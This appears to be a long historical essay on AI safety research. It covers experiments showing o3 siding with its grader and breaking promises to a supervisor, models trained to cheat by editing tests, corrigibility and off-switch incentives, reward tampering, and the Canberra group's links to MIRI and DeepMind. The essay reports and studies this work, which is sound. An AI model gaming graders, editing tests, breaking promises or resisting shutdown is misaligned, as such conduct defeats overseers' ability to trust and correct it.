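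One reply is that people are a weak comparison, because rewards are only one of many influences on the human brain. Another is that the objection depends on how designers build the agent. It affects the step from AIXI to a trained network, which Cohen and Hutter need for their argument about advanced agents, but not the theorems about AIXI or a machine that uses an explicit model to search for the plan with the highest predicted reward.

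The most important reply is that training may favour a network that works out what the grader rewards over one with a separate habit for each task, because working this out is a good way to earn reward under almost any scoring rule. Turner argued that reward-seeking agents were not the default outcome, but didn't deny that they were possible. Experiments are needed to find out whether they arise in practice.

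### Changing a model's beliefs about its grader

Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, designed such an experiment. Asking a model whom it wants to please is unreliable because it may recognise the question as a test, so they instead trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards one behaviour and another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. The other copy's documents swap these preferences. If the copies then behave differently, the difference shows which authority the model follows.

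To check the method, the researchers applied it to models they had trained to please a particular authority. It usually identified the right authority, although the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader in three of four sets of tests.

They then examined four stages of a single training run of OpenAI's o3, without safety training. Some documents concerned trivial matters, such as whether code should use single or double quotation marks. Across 14 sets of coding tests, later versions of the model sided more with the grader, whether it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. The model's choices changed comparatively little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, which makes it less likely that later versions simply absorbed the documents better.

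Another test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, but it could complete its task only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. When the late model believed that the grader rewards finishing the task, it broke promises about as often as it had before the documents. When it believed the opposite, it was honest most of the time, even though its documents said that OpenAI's leadership preferred it to finish the task.

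A fixed habit can't easily explain these results, so they count against a strong version of Turner's objection. But they don't show why the model follows its grader. It might value approval for its own sake or seek approval to protect some other goal, and Højmark and colleagues' definition deliberately covers both.

The experiments also link cheating on tests to pursuing reward. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. After this training, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned the cheating, which suggests that gpt-oss-120b had learned something broader than how to edit test files.

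The evidence for a trend still comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 2026), vigji tried to reproduce the trend with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but the effect did not appear. Olmo may not be a reward seeker, or the documents may not have changed its beliefs enough. Højmark and colleagues had needed many attempts to get their own documents to work and warned that a negative result on a new model would be hard to interpret.

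### Why varied training might favour reward seeking

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a mathematical account of why some traits spread during training. It aims to identify the pressures that make misaligned traits more common, so that developers can address the cause. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to study when training selects for one such trait, reward seeking, and hypothesizes that more varied training makes it more likely.

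In a toy model, reward seeking, the strategy of working out what the grader checks, can start out very rare and still dominate if training is varied enough. Suppose training reinforces 10,000 successful attempts. If they are spread over 10 environments, a trick that works in only one of them gets at most about 1,000 reinforcements. With 1,000 environments, it gets at most about 10. Reward seeking can get up to 10,000 in either case.

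Varied environments also favour general abilities other than reward seeking. In the discussion of *Physics of RL*, a reader pointed out that arithmetic works across environments and is unrelated to seeking reward. Sincerely trying to do what the developers intend is also a general strategy, and a model that did this would lose to a reward seeker only where the grader rewards something other than what they intend.

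The traits a model starts with also affect the outcome of training. Reward depends only on what a model does, so two motives that lead to the same action get the same reinforcement. In Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, traits that are common at the start tend to grow faster, which could let a good motive established by earlier training keep its lead.

Training could also select goals other than reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes a family of motives centred on doing well in training and argues that reward seeking is not special among them. According to Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, current models still cheat somewhat incoherently, but their cheating looks increasingly like the result of such motives.

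Turner was right that reward doesn't automatically become a trained agent's goal, as the coin-collecting agent shows. The o3 results suggest that it can become something close to one as training continues. But Cohen and Hutter's argument requires an agent that plans far ahead to secure its reward, and a model could look like a reward seeker in every o3 test while pursuing only the score on its current task. People couldn't trust such a model with unchecked work, but it would have no reason to stop them from switching it off the next day.

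## From forum posts and workshops to published papers

Turner published his objection on LessWrong, where readers had been arguing about AIXI and the dangers of advanced AI long before the Canberra group's safety papers. Some of those papers began at MIRI-funded workshops, and several use ideas from people at MIRI or close to it. Others continue a line of academic research that is as old as MIRI.

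### The MIRIx workshops

MIRI launched its MIRIx program in 2014, modelling the name on TEDx, which is used for independently organised TED events. Local volunteers ran the workshops and MIRI repaid their expenses. According to MIRI, a workshop could be a few friends reading papers over snacks and then going out to dinner, or several days of research on one problem. MIRI wanted more people to think about AI safety, and it was also looking for researchers to invite to its main workshops and to hire. It had begun 2014 with one full-time technical researcher. In its *2014 review* (2015), MIRI counted 14 active groups and about 85 people who had attended at least once.

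In Oxford, the Future of Humanity Institute hosted a MIRIx workshop to develop the technical agenda for AI safety. It named eight attendees, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Paul Christiano. The Canberra group drew on Hutter's students. Leike ran workshops there, and MIRI lists Everitt as the group's contact.

At least two papers came out of the Canberra workshops. The 2015 paper on causal and evidential decision theory started at one, with early contributions from Daswani and Filan and later feedback from MIRI's Nate Soares. In the 2016 paper on self-modification, Everitt and colleagues thank David Johnston and Samuel Rathmanner as the workshop participants who were not authors, which implies that the four authors also took part.

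The decision theory paper took up a topic from MIRI's research agenda. MIRI favoured two theories proposed by people around it, timeless and updateless decision theory. Everitt and colleagues noted that nobody had yet formalised either one explicitly, so they extended the two older theories from philosophy instead. They judged these by "whether you win", meaning which agent ends up with the most utility.

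Leike had met MIRI's researchers before MIRIx existed. The attendance lists in MIRI's *Research Workshops* place him at a week-long workshop in Oxford in November 2013, when he was still at the University of Freiburg. Also there were:

- Stuart Armstrong, whose principle for value learners Everitt and Hutter later used
- Daniel Dewey, who had proposed value learning
- Benja Fallenstein, later Leike's co-author on the grain of truth problem
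- Ramana Kumar, later Everitt's co-author on reward tampering
- Bas Steunebrink of IDSIA, the institute where Hutter had devised AIXI

In June 2015, Leike attended a MIRI workshop on decision theory in Berkeley, this time as an ANU student. Victoria Krakovna, who later worked with Everitt on corrupted rewards, also attended. The attendance lists show that some of these collaborators had met well before they published together, but they can't establish who gave whom an idea.

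### The acknowledgements as evidence

In his thesis, Leike thanks MIRI for enabling him to run MIRIx workshops. He also thanks Filan, Daswani, Emily Cutts Worthington and Buck Shlegeris for encouraging him to read more of LessWrong and Slate Star Codex, a blog with many of the same readers. Other students therefore encouraged his interest in the forum, as did MIRI's recruiting. But he thanks Hutter first, for the theory of universal AI and for forcing him to be absolutely rigorous in his mathematical arguments.

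Acknowledgements are good evidence that people were in contact, but weaker evidence of where an idea came from. A workshop may give people time to write up an idea they already had. For example, MIRI sponsored the workshop where the decision theory paper started, but an Australian Research Council grant supported the work itself.

Bibliographies suggest a stronger academic influence. The self-modification paper lists 25 works, of which thirteen are by Hutter and his students or by Legg, Orseau, Ring and Schmidhuber. Two have Soares of MIRI as first author, and none is a forum post. This count probably understates the forums' influence, since academics tend to cite the published version of an idea even if they first met it in a blog post or conversation.

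### Conservation of expected ethics

In a 2015 workshop paper, Armstrong, then at Oxford, discussed agents that learn their values from people and may have an incentive to steer that learning towards values that are easy to satisfy. His principle of conservation of expected ethics requires that an agent's actions not shift its beliefs about what is good in any direction it could predict.

Probability theory guarantees something similar for ordinary beliefs. Someone who gives rain a 30% chance can't expect the weather forecast to raise that figure on average. A value learner can get around this rule by rigging its sensor.

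Everitt and Hutter turned the principle into a condition on actions and proved that every action that passes their consistency test meets it.

The formal version also let them estimate how much the designers need to know. To recover the agent's prior over utility functions, the designers need the number of states with honest sensors to be at least the number of candidate functions divided by the number of possible rewards. The simulation had ten functions and seven rewards, so it required at least two such states.

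The theorem covered only one action and one reward, so the problem that motivated the principle, an agent's incentive to interfere with its later learning, couldn't arise.

### Corrigibility

MIRI released Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong's paper on corrigibility in 2014, and it appeared at a workshop on AI and ethics the following year. They studied an agent with an off button and asked how much utility the agent should assign to someone pressing the button. Every setting they considered had a drawback, as Burden (2023) explains in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*.

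Suppose the agent can follow a steady plan worth 6 or take a gamble with a 10% chance of being worth 10 and a 90% chance of being worth nothing.

| Utility of being switched off | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Follows the steady plan and stops anyone from pressing the button |
| 6 | Gambles, and gets itself switched off if it loses |
| 11 | Gets itself switched off at once |

The agent prefers to gamble in the middle row, even though that row looks like the natural compromise because it makes the agent indifferent between the steady plan and being switched off. If the gamble fails, being switched off is still worth 6 to the agent, so gambling is worth 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4, which is more than the steady plan.

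In 2016, the Canberra group only listed corrigibility as one of the remaining problems with its goal-preserving agent. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) sorted the proposed solutions into three main kinds. Designers can adjust the reward so that the agent is indifferent to a correction, build an agent that plans as if the correction will never happen, or make the agent uncertain about its reward function, so that it treats a person's attempt to switch it off as evidence that being off is better. Armstrong had shown by then that the first two are equivalent in a certain sense.

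In later work on reward tampering, Everitt and Hutter split corrigibility into three properties, which let them prove the weakest, tolerance, on its own. The proof covers much less than the original question of whether an agent would cooperate when people try to fix it.

### Quantilisers

Taylor's 2016 paper on quantilisers formalised this idea with a theorem before the Canberra group did. Her quantiliser takes a trusted base distribution over actions, such as those a person might take, ranks the actions by expected utility, and picks at random from the top fraction $q$ of the distribution. The expected harm is then at most $1/q$ times what the base distribution would cause. With $q=0.1$, a disaster is at most ten times as likely as it would be if the person acted.

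The idea of quantilisers could plausibly have reached Canberra from Taylor through a MIRI workshop on machine learning and safety in August 2016. Taylor, Krakovna and Filan attended, and one topic was mild optimisation, the family of methods that includes quantilisers. Krakovna's joint paper with Everitt on corrupted rewards appeared the following year. The workshop list doesn't show that the idea spread this way.

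The 2017 paper got its regret bound by replacing the trusted distribution with a random choice among all high-reward states. Designers no longer had to supply a model of human behaviour, but they lost the protection it offers. If there are many harmful options but people rarely choose them, those options are rare in Taylor's distribution and common in the 2017 version.

Restoring the trusted distribution is difficult. In Cohen and colleagues' 2024 argument, designers approximate it with a model trained to imitate people, and the model assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 to a plan of maximising reward. A quantiliser that draws from the top thousandth of the model's plans would then select that plan.

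### Objections and corrections

Ideas and criticism also went the other way. In its 2014 *Research Updates*, MIRI announced three posts by Rob Bensinger, including "Solomonoff Cartesianism" and "The Problem with AIXI". They were part of a series on how an agent that is part of the world should learn about it, which MIRI counted as one semi-technical report. Everitt, Leike and Hutter took up a related problem in their 2015 decision theory paper. In 2025, Wyeth and Hutter called AIXI a "Cartesian dualist", language that MIRI had applied to it eleven years earlier.

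MIRI also publicised the group's results. In 2016 it posted a recording of Leike's talk on general reinforcement learning online, along with other talks from its summer colloquium. Its June 2017 newsletter, which the Future of Life Institute republished, listed the corrupted reward paper as a new alignment paper.

Forum readers could dispute what a theorem meant for real agents without finding an error in its proof. In the discussion of Cohen, Catt and Hutter's paper on asymptotic optimality, people argued over whether a Bayesian agent would be any safer. Turner did not dispute the theorems about AIXI but questioned whether they describe trained networks.

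Later papers corrected some of the mathematics. The clearest example is the 2025 correction of Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein's paper on the grain of truth problem. A smaller revision concerned self-modification. The 2016 paper's summary lists two conditions, foresight and judging by the current utility function. The 2018 review adds a third, that the reward function must not itself endorse self-modification. The 2016 paper already assumed this formally, but the review makes its importance clear. Methods that learn without a model of the world violate the current-utility condition, Q-learning violates the foresight condition, and an agent that learns its reward function may violate the new one.

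### A bibliography for the field

Everitt wrote the 2018 review with Hutter and Gary Lea, also at ANU, for the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. They wanted to help new researchers enter the field and give traditional AI researchers an overview of it. Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy had published an extensive survey in 2014, but the field had grown quickly since then.

The review maps nine research agendas and draws lines between related problems, which helped readers see that different groups were using different names for similar things. For example, MIRI's "error tolerance" was close to DeepMind's "interruptibility". Everitt and colleagues had to infer an agenda for ANU from recent publications, and they listed reward and data corruption, corrigibility, self-modification and decision theory.

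The review also cited blog posts the same way as journal articles. Its discussion of whether it is hard to give a machine the right goals cites Bostrom's book, a critique by Ernest Davis in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*, and a reply to Davis on MIRI's blog. A researcher who would never have searched a forum could now find such arguments by author and year.

In a 2016 blog post, Christiano challenged the foundations of AIXI by arguing that the universal prior is malign. Some of the programs in the prior describe whole worlds, which may contain intelligent agents. If these agents realise that someone elsewhere is making decisions with the universal prior, they have a reason to influence the predictions their world contributes. Leike and Hutter's bad priors depend on an odd choice of machine, but Christiano's argument would apply to ordinary choices too. Everitt and colleagues call the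 argument "somewhat intricate" and say it is unclear how far the problem would affect any practical agent.

The review covers many topics in about twenty pages, so it rarely has room to weigh the evidence. It states that functional decision theory, a newer proposal from Yudkowsky and Soares, appears to avoid all known weaknesses of causal and evidential theory, and cites only the proposal itself. Three years earlier, Everitt and Hutter had applied a higher standard to MIRI's earlier theories, asking for an explicit formalisation. A reader new to the field could easily assume that experts endorse a work because the review cites it.

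### Borrowed respectability or an older tradition

By one account, the Canberra group made forum ideas respectable. The subject did need respectability. Leike wrote in 2016 that serious researchers had avoided human-level AI for decades, that "crackpots" had mostly filled the gap, and that this had damaged the subject's reputation. Burden's history partly supports this account. Burden dates the shift from speculation to reasoning with decision theory and probability to the 2000s, treats online communities as important to it, and concentrates on Yudkowsky and Bostrom.

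In the other account, the group had its own, older source. Yudkowsky founded the institute that became MIRI in 2000, the year Hutter proposed AIXI, so neither tradition is much older. The 2018 review traces the argument for goal preservation to Schmidhuber and Omohundro. MIRI also borrowed from the academics. Fallenstein and Soares's 2014 paper on self-reference takes the phrase "space-time embedded intelligence" from the title of a 2012 paper by Orseau and Ring.

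Which account fits better depends on the topic.

| Topic on the ANU agenda | Academic source | Source in or near MIRI |
|---|---|---|
| Reward corruption | Ring and Orseau's delusion box, 2011 | Armstrong's principle, 2015, and Taylor's quantilisers, 2016 |
| Self-modification | Schmidhuber, Omohundro, Orseau and Ring, Hibbard | A MIRIx workshop |
| Decision theory | Causal and evidential theories from philosophy | MIRI's research agenda and a MIRIx workshop |
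| Corrigibility | Q-learning, as a partial answer | The 2014 corrigibility paper |

The academic papers on reward corruption and self-modification came first and already had formal models. People near MIRI contributed remedies and an occasion to work on the problems. Corrigibility best supports the first account, because MIRI supplied both the question and the name. Even there, the mathematics did more than make informal ideas "respectable", since the group's theorems also showed where informal arguments such as Omohundro's fail.

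## From Canberra to DeepMind's safety team

Several of the people who turned these ideas into theorems later worked for DeepMind, the London AI company that Google bought in early 2014. One of DeepMind's founders had been Hutter's student, so the connection is older than the safety papers.

### A founder who had studied AIXI

Shane Legg finished his doctorate under Hutter at the University of Lugano in 2008. According to Wikipedia's *Shane Legg*, he won a $10,000 prize from the Canadian Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which shared its name with the organisation that later became MIRI. In 2010 he left academia to found DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. In *From academia to industry*, Legg describes their plan as combining machine learning with neuroscience to create artificial agents with general intelligence.

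DeepMind's founders were discussing safety before Hutter's Canberra students joined them and brought new methods for studying it. While Leike and Everitt were still working on their theses, Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman (2015) wrote in *General Purpose Learning Machines* that everyone should think very seriously about the safety and ethics of AI.

Legg is now Google DeepMind's Chief AGI Scientist. In September 2026 the company launched the DeepMind Institute, which publishes essays on artificial general intelligence, with Legg as managing editor and one of three directors. *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the directors' opening essay lists possible loss of control over self-improving systems among their concerns. Legg told the Financial Times that a proposal to slow the release of the most advanced models was "worth considering".

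### Who else moved

After finishing his thesis in 2016, Leike spent six months at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and then joined DeepMind to do experimental safety research. According to Wikipedia's *Jan Leike*, he moved to OpenAI in 2021. There he worked on InstructGPT, an early language model trained to follow instructions, and on ChatGPT and GPT-4.

In mid-2023 Leike and Ilya Sutskever took charge of OpenAI's new Superalignment team. The team gave itself four years to work out how to align superintelligent AI, and planned to build a trustworthy automated researcher of roughly human ability to do much of the work. Daniel Filan, who had co-written the self-modification paper as a student in Canberra, interviewed Leike about the plan in AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023).

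Leike joined Anthropic in May 2024. In Foresight Institute's *Jan Leike*, which gives his position as of spring 2026, he writes that he leads the company's Alignment Science team. But in September, Stanciuc (2026) called Evan Hubinger the alignment science lead in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Leike's job may have changed by then, or the two titles may describe different jobs.

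Everitt stayed at DeepMind. In late 2025 he described himself as an AGI safety researcher there and the leader of a group that studies agents' incentives (Everitt, 2025). Orseau and Krakovna, who had not been Hutter's students, were at DeepMind by 2017 and wrote safety papers with the Canberra group.

Hutter moved to DeepMind in 2019, a year after postponing PhD scholarships and a postdoctoral position. When the University of Cambridge announced a talk of his in February 2026, it still listed him as a senior researcher at DeepMind and a professor at ANU. He has co-written many of the safety papers, but his main subject remains the mathematics of universal AI.

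Some of Hutter's other students worked on different subjects at DeepMind. Lattimore co-wrote a standard textbook on bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards. Catt finished his thesis in 2022 under Hutter and Joel Veness, who had earlier led the work on MC-AIXI-CTW. Google DeepMind's *Publications* lists Catt, Hutter and Veness as co-authors of "Self-Predictive Universal AI" (2023), a theoretical paper on agents that predict their own actions.

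After writing AIXIjs, Aslanides joined DeepMind and turned to safety. He co-wrote a 2022 paper that used one language model to find questions that provoke harmful answers from another. Cohen went to Oxford and then Berkeley, so the research on mentors and pessimistic agents continued mostly outside DeepMind, although Hutter co-wrote several of the papers.

### What the author lists show

The August 2017 paper on corrupted rewards by Everitt and colleagues had two authors from ANU and three from DeepMind. *AI Safety Gridworlds*, which followed three months later, had eight authors, all affiliated with DeepMind, and only Everitt also listed ANU. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), which set out a plan for learning from human feedback, listed no ANU affiliation. Neither did *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021), which presented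 graphical tests for what an agent has reason to influence.

| Paper | Date | Authors | Listing ANU | Listing DeepMind | Hutter's past or current doctoral students |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted rewards | August 2017 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Gridworlds | November 2017 | 8 | 1 | 8 | 3 |
| Reward modeling | November 2018 | 6 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| Agent incentives | 2021 | 5 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Reward tampering | March 2021 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 1 |

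In the final version of the reward tampering paper, Everitt and Hutter each list both DeepMind and the Australian National University. Everitt listed only DeepMind on his other paper that year, so he probably included the university on this one because the work began there.

The lists show that a small set of people kept working together as they changed employers, but they are weaker evidence about ideas. An affiliation doesn't always show where someone did the work. David Krueger, for example, worked on the 2018 paper as an intern at DeepMind but gave his affiliation as Mila, a research institute in Montreal.

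### A shared set of problems

When the gridworlds team began, AI safety researchers had not agreed on what their problems were. Shared data sets such as ImageNet had sped up research on image recognition, and the team wanted their games to do the same for safety research. They released them as open source and hoped later versions would include three-dimensional worlds with realistic physics, and perhaps safety competitions.

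"AI Safety Gridworlds" divides the problems into two types. In a robustness problem, the reward the agent sees matches what the designers want, but the agent has trouble earning it. For example, an agent learns to cross a bridge over lava and is then tested with the bridge shifted by one tile. In a specification problem, the reward the agent sees doesn't match what the designers want.

An agent has a reason to become more robust, because it will then earn more reward, but no reason to correct a reward function that rewards the wrong thing. The team therefore concluded that specification problems probably deserve higher priority. The argument resembles those the Canberra papers had made about incentives, but it does not need a universal prior.

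The team's citations and acknowledgements show how much else went into the games.

| Problem | Type | Main source of the idea |
|---|---|---|
| Safe interruptibility | Specification | Orseau and Armstrong's theory |
| Side effects | Specification | Machine-learning researchers at Google and OpenAI |
| Absent supervisor | Specification | Armstrong, with a game developed jointly with MIRI |
| Reward gaming | Specification | OpenAI's boat race, and Ring and Orseau's delusion box |
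| Self-modification | Robustness | Orseau and Ring, Hibbard, and the Canberra group |
| Distributional shift | Robustness | Mainstream machine learning |
| Adversaries | Robustness | Bandit theory and research on misleading inputs |
| Safe exploration | Robustness | Mainstream machine learning and control theory |

Only self-modification comes mainly from research on AIXI-like agents, though that research also contributed to interruptibility and reward gaming. For safe exploration, the team cited surveys of reinforcement learning rather than the Canberra work on death. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord suggested the tomato game. The team also thanked Bostrom, Christiano and several others for their comments.

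### From ideal agents to human feedback

The gridworlds left out learning a reward function from people because the team found it hard to represent in a gridworld. But the team considered reward learning a general approach to specification problems. If a program could learn to predict the hidden performance score, designers could use its predictions as the reward, which would close the gap between the reward and the performance score.

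In 2017 Leike, Legg and Miljan Martic of DeepMind published a method for training an agent on human preferences, with Christiano, Amodei and Tom Brown of OpenAI. People compare pairs of short video clips, and a neural network learns to predict which clip they prefer. The predictions then serve as the agent's reward. People used the method to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is hard to define in a hand-written reward function.

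The 2018 plan extended this approach, which Leike and colleagues call reward modeling. A reward model learns from a user's feedback on what an agent does, and at the same time the agent learns to maximise the model's reward. The user judges results and doesn't have to know which earlier actions produced them, so an agent could in principle learn to do things that the user can't.

Much of the problem's formal description would look familiar in Canberra, since the agent acts on its whole history and may not see the full state of the world. But the paper has no universal prior, and its central claims are assumptions for experiments to test:

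1. A learning system can infer the user's intentions accurately enough.
2. For many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it.

The second assumption fails for a bare yes-or-no answer, because checking it may take as much work as finding it. Leike and colleagues reply that the user can also ask for an explanation, which is usually easier to check than to produce.

They also give a short argument that a suitable reward function exists. Let $H$ be the set of histories in which the agent does what the user intends. If some policy can keep the agent's history in $H$, consider the reward

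$$r(h)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } h\in H,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Any policy that maximises this reward behaves as intended. The argument doesn't show that a user's feedback can ever identify $H$, so the plan depends on the first assumption.

The theory of corrupted rewards explains why the condition "accurately enough" is hard to meet, since an agent that maximises the learned reward may settle on one of the few outcomes that the model badly overrates. The user keeps giving feedback during training, so they can correct the score once they see what the agent is doing, but only if they recognise that the outcome is bad.

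For tasks too complicated for a person to judge alone, the plan is to apply reward modeling recursively. An agent trained on an easier task helps the user evaluate the next agent, which can then help evaluate a more advanced one. Errors could accumulate with each round. If each round preserved 95% of the correct judgements, and errors were independent and never corrected, about 77% would remain correct after five rounds.

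Leike and colleagues wanted a method good enough for practical use. They compared this aim to spaceflight, which was possible without a theory unifying gravity with the other forces. They thought it was enough to be confident that each new system was better aligned than the current ones. They did not promise success, and they left aside the question of whose preferences an agent should follow.

Much of Leike's later career fits the plan. He still defines the hard problem as training AI systems to follow human intent on tasks that people find difficult to evaluate directly. His publications from OpenAI include *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), on language models that help people find mistakes in code. The Superalignment team planned to build an automated researcher, which would have extended the same idea from judging work to doing alignment research.

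### The Causal Incentives Working Group

Everitt continued to study incentives with mathematical models. In 2019 he discussed the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal models with Ryan Carey at the Future of Humanity Institute, as Carey (2024) recalls in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*. According to the institute, the two founded a working group in late 2020, with other members from Oxford and Toronto.

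The project aimed to understand agents' incentives, since training can give an agent reasons to resist correction or manipulate its users in ways that its designers don't expect. *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams*, by Everitt, Carey and colleagues, describes the project as a formal theory of incentives. Some of its papers return to topics from Canberra. Eric Langlois and Everitt extended the work on safe interruptibility by studying how Q-learning and Sarsa respond when someone overrides an agent's actions. Later papers compare decision theories and analyse different definitions of human control, including corrigibility.

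Other papers go beyond the questions studied in Canberra to cover fairness, deception and intention. In one of them, Sebastian Farquhar, Carey and Everitt ask how designers can let a system pursue a goal but keep it from using certain means. For example, a news app might show useful articles, which hold a reader's attention for 60 minutes a day, or inflammatory ones. These hold a calm reader for only 40 minutes, but they gradually make the reader angry, and an angry reader stays for 90.

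A system that maximises reading time will choose the inflammatory articles. With a path-specific objective, it counts only the time the reader would spend if their mood had not changed. That is 60 minutes for the useful articles and 40 for the inflammatory ones, so it chooses the useful ones. If inflammatory articles held even a calm reader for 70 minutes, the system would still choose them and the reader would still become angry. Removing a motive to cause harm doesn't prevent the harm as a side effect, as with the agent that crosses the rock tile because it is on the shortest route.

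The group has also studied what agents must know. Jonathan Richens and Everitt proved in 2024 that an agent that keeps performing well when its environment changes must have learned a causal model of it. In 2025 Everitt added that an agent needs less causal knowledge to handle a variety of tasks than to cope with changes in its environment. Both results support the assumption behind the tamper-resistant designs that a capable agent contains a model of the world.

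By then the group's links with ANU were slight. *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI* (Carey, Fox and Everitt, 2023) lists 13 members, with five at Oxford, two at Google DeepMind and none at ANU. The Causal Incentives Working Group lists 20 papers up to 2024, and Hutter is an author of only one, the paper on reward tampering. In 2026 the group still had a direct connection to DeepMind's safety work through Richens, a member of the company's alignment team.

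### What DeepMind took from Canberra

The clearest technical idea to carry over was the model of corrupted rewards. Everitt and Hutter note that it was the basis for REALab, where Uesato and colleagues tested decoupled approval. These experiments with neural networks came a little over three years after the theoretical paper that defined the model.

The evidence of influence on DeepMind's broader safety plans is mostly about who worked on them. Everitt, Krakovna and Legg co-wrote DeepMind's long 2025 paper on its technical approach to AGI safety. So did Turner, who had questioned whether trained agents pursue reward at all. One of the paper's main proposals is "amplified oversight", in which AI systems help people judge work that they couldn't judge alone. Recursive reward modeling had the same aim, but so did methods that Christiano and others developed elsewhere. None of these methods depends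 on a theorem about AIXI.

DeepMind would probably have had a safety team without the Canberra group. Its founders already took safety seriously, and researchers at Oxford, MIRI and OpenAI supplied many of the early problems. Learning from human feedback, the method that most influenced commercial AI, came from a collaboration between DeepMind and OpenAI. The group's contribution is easier to see in the early attention to tampering, interruption and self-modification, which mainstream machine learning researchers had largely ignored because the agents of the time could do so little.

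### What experiments could not replace

The great advantage of human feedback over the theory of ideal agents was that people could use it. OpenAI used reward models to train InstructGPT and ChatGPT, whereas nobody can run AIXI. But a successful experiment only shows how a method works for the system tested, and a stronger system may behave differently. Everitt and Hutter wanted designs that would give an agent no incentive to tamper, however capable it became. Leike and colleagues treated theoretical guarantees as only one of five ways to build trust in an agent, alongside design choices, testing, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and formal verification.

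Irreversible mistakes also received less attention. In reward modeling, the user gives feedback after the agent acts, which is too late if the result is a catastrophe. The user could judge simulated or proposed actions instead, but would then depend on accurate predictions of their effects. Cohen and his co-authors continued to work on this problem with agents that no one can yet build.

Everitt and Hutter called their work complementary to reward modeling. They asked how to keep an agent from tampering with an otherwise well-designed reward-modeling system. Their answers require either a separate reward function that can score predicted states or a reliable account of how feedback relates to what people want. A language model trained on human preferences usually has neither, since its reward model scores finished answers and only estimates what people would approve of.
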